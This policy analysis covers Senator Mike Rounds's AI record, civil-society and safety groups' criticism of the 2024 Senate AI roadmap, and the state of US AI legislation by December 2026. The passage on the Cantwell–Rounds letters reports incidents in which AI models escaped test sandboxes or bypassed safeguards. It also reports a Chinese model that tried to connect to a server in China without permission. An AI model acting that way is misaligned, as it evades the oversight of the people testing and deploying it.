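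The bill's name refers to Homestake, a former gold mine in South Dakota that now houses a deep underground laboratory. The state authority that runs the laboratory supports the bill, as do three South Dakota universities, OpenAI and Microsoft. Deep mines are a reasonable place to look for unusual microbes, but the local interest also helps to explain why a programme to collect samples became the project's first bill.

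By Votewiser's count, none of the 65 bills and resolutions that Rounds introduced in the 2025–2026 Congress had become law by 29 November 2026. That figure makes his record look worse than it is, because it includes resolutions that were never meant to become law and leaves out any text that Congress copied into a larger bill, which is the route Rounds recommended. Still, his stand-alone AI bills have made little visible progress.

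His AI bills also resemble the rest of his work. Defence is the most common subject of all the bills he sponsored or co-sponsored in that Congress, followed by finance and then health. He has mostly applied AI to fields he already knew, rather than treating AI developers as an industry that needs its own regulator.

### State laws

Rounds has taken no clear public position on preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by a federal one. On 1 July 2025, he joined the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who later that month co-sponsored Rounds's sandbox bill, cast the only vote to keep it. Rounds's vote is only weak evidence of his view, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Rounds does not appear to have explained his own vote.

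The question came back in March 2026, when the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours preemption by Congress. Rounds gave a hint of his instincts in another field on 9 November 2026, when he voted against taking up a bill on energy permits because it would have moved some disputes over power lines from state officials to a federal commission. He wrote that South Dakota landowners deserved to negotiate at state and local level first. He could still consistently prefer a national rule for AI, because a power line crosses particular people's land while an AI model is sold everywhere at once.

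### Standards and testing in 2026

Rounds discussed AI at several public events in 2026. At an Armed Services hearing on 13 May, he discussed it with the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and the head of the nuclear weapons agency, according to his office's *Rounds Discusses AI with Witnesses at Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2026). On 11 June he took part in a Banking Committee hearing on AI and "American Dominance", according to his office's *Rounds Discusses AI at Senate Banking Committee Hearing* (2026). The witnesses included Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who had criticised the guest list of the first forum. Neither notice includes his questions, so the hearings are evidence of his interest in AI but not of his views.

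He was on friendly terms with at least one leading developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 2 October he appeared with its staff at South Dakota Mines, an engineering university in Rapid City. He called for continued investment in AI and stressed public trust, according to News Radio KOTA's *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also wanted students to keep learning to think critically as AI spread through schools.

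Eleven days later he and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, signed a letter that cited safety failures by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They sent it to the president's science office and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped sandboxes (isolated computer environments for testing), bypassed safeguards or done other unexpected things. The number refers to incidents under examination, not to confirmed escapes.

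The letter had three main requests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* and to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*:

- **Standards.** NIST and its AI testing centre should speed up work on standards for advanced AI. These should cover the places where companies train and test models and use them internally, as well as the finished products.
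- **Testing.** The centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories should be able to test models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and escape from test environments. Universities and private evaluators should test them too.
- **Defence.** Agencies should make more use of AI to protect computer systems.

The request for outside testers addresses a real weakness. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in September that his group had investigated one hacking incident at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI decides who may examine its unreleased models, and confidentiality agreements restrict some of what testers can publish. Additional testers would still depend on the company unless they also had a right of access. In its summary, the committee asks that agencies have "the capacity to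 independently test" models, which would not require companies to hand them over. Testing under the Trump administration had been voluntary.

The two senators wrote to Clayton again on 17 November. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted the letter, which concentrates on cybersecurity. It begins with four recent events:

- AI had found serious flaws, decades old, in PHP, software that runs millions of websites.
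- Some American banks could not tell whether an AI agent in a customer's account was working for the customer.
- Japan had suffered a series of cyberattacks and data leaks.
- Researchers at the AI company Cohere reported that a Chinese model, Qwen, had tried to connect to a server in China without permission.

The senators noted that the last case did not establish "deliberate malicious behavior". Still, while Rounds worried in 2023 that China would build better AI, by 2026 he was also worried about Chinese models inside American systems.

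The senators' main proposal was a national "grand challenge", a format the roadmap had also recommended. Government, companies and researchers would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and NIST would measure whether this shortened the time between discovering a flaw and protecting people from it. The senators also wanted security standards for the AI agents that do this work, with audits, continuous monitoring and limits on access. Those standards would apply mainly to defensive tools, a smaller category than the advanced models in the October letter.

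Both letters were joint work, and the committee's Democrats published the first, so Rounds might not have written the same words alone. But the letters do mark a shift in what he is willing to sign. At the first forum, the danger he described was fake speech, photos and video, which made people wonder "if seeing is truly believing". By October 2026 he was describing AI systems that broke out of their test environments. His preferred remedies have changed less. He still wants existing agencies to set standards and do research, and still combines safety measures with calls to use more AI.

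### Pausing, and the frontier AI bills

Rounds appears to have made no public statement for or against a pause in AI development, although calls for a slowdown had reached the White House by late September 2026. His other remarks suggest that he would oppose a pause that bound only American companies. On 2 October, three days after President Trump met AI executives, he called for more investment, and seven weeks later in Halifax he repeated his argument about adversaries. That argument would not rule out a pause that China verifiably joined, but he doesn't seem to have discussed one.

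Rounds also does not appear to have backed or opposed any of the 2026 bills to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models). Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September, and Cantwell publicly raised concerns about it (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Rounds's letters with Cantwell put him closer to the supporters of federal testing than his bills do. But the hard choice in such a law is whether the government can compel tests and stop a release, and Rounds has asked for better tests without saying who should be able to act on a bad result.

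## What did safety and civil-society groups object to, and how have their objections held up?

Some of the critics' complaints about the roadmap contradict each other. Civil-rights and accountability groups said the senators had neglected harm that AI was already doing. Groups that worry about catastrophe mostly liked the choice of subjects but wanted binding rules. Others thought the senators took extreme risks too seriously. The technology industry was largely pleased. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected twenty reactions and found those from civil society "almost uniformly negative".

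### Harms that AI was already causing

Cody Venzke of the ACLU gave the example of tenant-screening software, which can attach a criminal or eviction record to the wrong person because two people have similar names. He said these errors harm Black and Latino people most. The senators only acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning that a system may treat one group worse than another even if nobody intends it. The ACLU wanted a law requiring that people be told when AI is used in decisions about them, that systems be audited for discrimination, and that a system be taken out of use if its operators could not fix it.

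Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, called the roadmap "more like a treadmill". His group had already drafted a model law, the Online Civil Rights Act. It would ban algorithmic discrimination, require testing for bias before and after a system goes into use, and give people a right to an explanation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024) that the senators had planned for developing AI but not for regulating it. AI Now wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them, which is close to what some of the groups concerned about catastrophic risks asked for.

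Nik Marda of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said the roadmap mentioned "bias" as many times as "space debris", according to *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a Washington Post article reposted by Digital Arizona News. He was right if "biased" is counted as "bias". In the text that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published, "space debris" appears three times, all in one paragraph about using AI to manage it. "Bias" appears once in the recommendations, and "biased" appears twice in the appendix.

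A word count is a poor measure of a policy, though. The senators also wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination laws, and they asked committees to look for gaps in how existing law applies to AI. They suggested that Congress could, if necessary, require testing and explanations for particular high-risk uses. Venzke's objection is stronger than Marda's because it concerns what the senators asked for. Existing civil-rights law does little for a rejected tenant who never learns that software was involved. On disclosure, the senators suggested only that committees consider transparency rules, including best practices for disclosing the use of AI.

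### The shadow report

On 20 May 2024, five days after the roadmap came out, a coalition published a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). Thirteen groups wrote it, including Friends of the Earth, AI Now, EPIC and the racial-justice group Color of Change. EPIC (2024) counted itself and "52 other organizations and advocates", including individual academics, as supporters. The ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee did not sign.

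The coalition thought it "futile" to analyse the roadmap in depth. It called instead for enforceable laws on eleven subjects and gathered 206 sources to show that Congress already had enough evidence to act. The table compares six of its demands with what the senators recommended.

| Subject | Shadow report | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Counter bias, and give affected communities power over whether AI is used | Apply existing law and look for gaps |
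| Privacy | Limit data collection, to remove the incentive for mass surveillance | Pass a privacy law that covers data collection, among other things |
| Work | Put workers in a decision-making position | Consult workers and unions; support retraining |
| Immigration | Protect immigrants from AI surveillance | Improve the immigration system for skilled technical workers |
| Competition | Enforce competition law against dominant technology companies | Report on laws that affect companies' ability to compete |
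| Climate | Stop AI from undermining climate policy through energy use and disinformation | Survey data centres' energy use; limit demand to keep costs down and compete with China |

The coalition and the roadmap were closest on privacy, but they addressed different problems on work and immigration. The coalition's demands are also broad. A committee told to "counter systemic bias" has nearly as much to work out as one the roadmap asks to "explore" an issue, although the coalition was much clearer that the result should be a law.

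Some of the coalition's factual claims were too strong. It said the senators had left AI's environmental effects "entirely" out of the conversation, but they had made two recommendations on energy. It also said the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law enforcement technology, but one guest, Surya Mattu, had co-written a well-known 2016 ProPublica investigation into racial bias in software that courts use to predict reoffending. The coalition had better grounds to complain about its own exclusion. Of the thirteen groups that wrote the shadow report, only Color of Change appears on the roadmap's list of participants.

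The coalition was impatient with talk of catastrophe. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, which works on immigration, said the AI debate had been "stuck in a conversation about existential threats". She wanted hearings on questions Congress could answer immediately, such as how agencies buy AI and who oversees them (Hendrix, 2024, *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*).

### Groups worried about catastrophe

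The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic risks, was the harshest critic among these groups. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the senators' roadmap had "no destination". He complained that they had produced no draft legislation after a year of listening. His group had published a model bill that would create a federal office to collect information about dangerous AI capabilities and prepare to intervene.

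Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, called the range of the roadmap "an impressive achievement". The senators had adopted several measures it had campaigned for, including money for AI work at NIST. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) also urged Congress to pass legislation soon, so it disagreed with Green-Lowe more about the roadmap than about what Congress should do next.

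The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, took a middle position. Its president, Max Tegmark, had been a guest at the innovation forum. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed the senators' recognition of risks from AGI and asked for "commonsense regulation". A month later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), his colleagues proposed answers to many of the questions that the senators had left to committees:

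- **Which models to regulate.** A model would need a licence if it crossed any one of several thresholds. Examples were 10^25 computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of ability.
- **Who tests them.** Independent auditors, whom the government would employ or accredit, would examine each model. The developer would have to prove it safe, and the auditors could prohibit its release.
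- **Who is in charge.** A central federal authority would oversee advanced models, perhaps starting inside the Energy or Commerce Department.
- **Who pays for harm.** Developers of the most advanced systems would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

The institute also argued that Congress shouldn't wait for an agreed definition of AGI, because risk grows with a system's abilities rather than starting at a particular threshold. This is a good objection to the roadmap's plan to define AGI first and make policy afterwards.

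Using computing power as a threshold was more contentious. According to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security liked the roadmap because it tied rules on biological risks to specific capabilities rather than proxies such as computing power. The institute replied, in effect, that regulators need some way to choose which models to test, and that training computation was the best predictor available before testing. The two positions are compatible if regulators use computation to choose which models to test and the results to choose which rules apply. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. The institute thought that fewer than ten existing systems exceeded its threshold in 2024, and the number would rise as companies trained larger models.

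### Too much alarm, or about right

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, made nearly the opposite complaint. He liked the senators' plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects. But he objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", particularly new export controls and the idea of treating some AI systems like nuclear secrets.

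His description of the risks as unempirical has held up poorly. By October 2026, Rounds himself was citing models that had escaped test environments and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents were far from apocalyptic, and they don't show that classifying a commercial model would work. His doubts about the remedies therefore still deserve an answer.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, approved of the roadmap because it put American leadership first and avoided what she saw as Europe's mistakes. She wanted Congress to rely on guidelines and incentives where it could, and to do more to help people adopt AI. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that the roadmap contained no "AI scaremongering" and didn't call for a single federal AI agency.

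Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and a guest at the innovation forum, thought this support was damning because the roadmap's loudest supporters were the people who benefited most from inaction. But the roadmap also had supporters outside industry, including Elizabeth Shuler, the head of the AFL-CIO, who called it an "important start".

### The senators' reply

Schumer answered that the group had never meant to write the bills. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he told the Senate, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. According to The Hill, he told reporters, "We're not kicking the ball down the road," and predicted that a good number of committees would produce bills that Congress could pass before the end of 2024. Young defended the wording more bluntly: "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement,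 we embrace vagueness." Venkatasubramanian replied that vagueness amounted to accepting the status quo.

Young's explanation is probably the most accurate. The group had two members from each party, and a document with firm positions on discrimination or liability might have lost one party's support. But his explanation also supports the critics, since it means the senators left the guardrails vague partly because they disagreed about them.

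Schumer went further on his own than the group did. In the same speech, he said many large AI systems "have bias built into them". Later that month, he urged committee chairs to report bills that would "curb harmful bias", according to his *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

Rounds does not appear to have answered the civil-rights or safety groups directly. The closest he came was before the roadmap's release, when he called it a "profile of different ideas" for committee leaders, according to Axios' *Rounds on what's next for AI policy* (2024). After the release he defended the spending, and his office published praise from his home state in *South Dakota stakeholders respond to Rounds AI roadmap*, which quoted José-Marie Griffiths, the university president who had been a guest at the workforce forum.

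### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said in May 2024 that the "real test" was whether the four senators would help deliver the guardrails as well as the investment. That is a fair test, and the table applies it to five recommendations that did not depend on the $32 billion.

| Recommendation | Result by early December 2026 |
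|---|---|
| Comprehensive privacy law | Apparently none |
| Action on intimate deepfakes | The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025 |
| Rules on when to test models before release | No general requirement |
| Risk regime based on capabilities | None |
| Definition and analysis of AGI | A Pentagon committee, but no national policy |

The deepfake law is the clear success. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in June 2024, a month after the roadmap, but the roadmap may not have led to the bill, since the subject already had wide support. Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended.

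The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including the path towards AGI, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. That covers part of the analysis the senators wanted, but only for military policy.

The groups focused on catastrophic risk were mainly concerned with testing and a risk regime, on which Congress had bills but no law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that several bills were competing but none had enough support to move. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order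 shutdowns. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Klobuchar on an unreleased bill.

The broadest bill came from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June draft called for independent safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. It lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats because it would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

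By 4 December three stronger proposals were on the table, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

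- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

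These proposals are much closer to the Future of Life Institute's plan of June 2024 than to the roadmap. The institute had asked for a central authority, approval before release, the power to stop a release and stricter liability, and each of these appears in at least one of the three. But any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Were the forums a stalling tactic?

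Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic", diverting momentum for regulation into a closed, industry-dominated process. They were right that legislation was slow. Schumer had wanted laws by the end of 2024. The Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out, and the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved other AI bills that summer. In his *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*, Schumer called many of those summer bills "exactly what I had in mind". But none of the three election bills became law. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which the roadmap cited, cleared the Commerce Committee in July 2024 and then lapsed. A new version, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), was back at the first stage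 in February 2026.

There is some evidence that the forums caused delay. Eight months passed between the first forum and the roadmap, a third of a two-year Congress. One of the election bills had been waiting since September 2023, the month of the first forum. Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change asked why Schumer had not called the committee chairs together after that forum instead of in May. Schumer also controlled which bills reached a vote, and the shadow report noted that he had kept antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies off the floor in 2022. That shows he could hold up a bill, but not that he held up AI legislation. Supporting the charge would take an example of an AI bill that Schumer or a committee chair held back because of the forums, and Kak and West did not name one.

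The shadow report's main evidence is a timeline that compares the Senate's meetings with action elsewhere, such as the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. The comparison is unfair in places. European lawmakers approved their act in March 2024, almost three years after the European Commission proposed it. A president can issue an order without Congress, but the next president can cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's in January 2025.

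Other obstacles would have existed without the forums. Rumman Chowdhury, though critical of the roadmap, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. Policy analysts and some congressional aides had similar doubts, according to ABC17 News' *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI*. Republicans then won the Senate and the presidency. In Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicted that bias would no longer be much of a priority. Cruz, the new chairman of the Commerce Committee, proposed letting AI companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about AI a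 "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves.

The forums ended in December 2023, and Congress had still passed no general AI safety or civil-rights law three years later. The forums can explain at most a few months of that delay. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, who co-wrote the shadow report, argued more narrowly that industry had secured "a crucial period of time in which Congress could have acted". That argument is harder to dismiss. Democrats held both the Senate and the White House until January 2025, and a bill that left committee in November 2023 would have had eight months more to pass than one that left in July 2024. But Republicans controlled the House throughout, so even an earlier bill would have needed their support.
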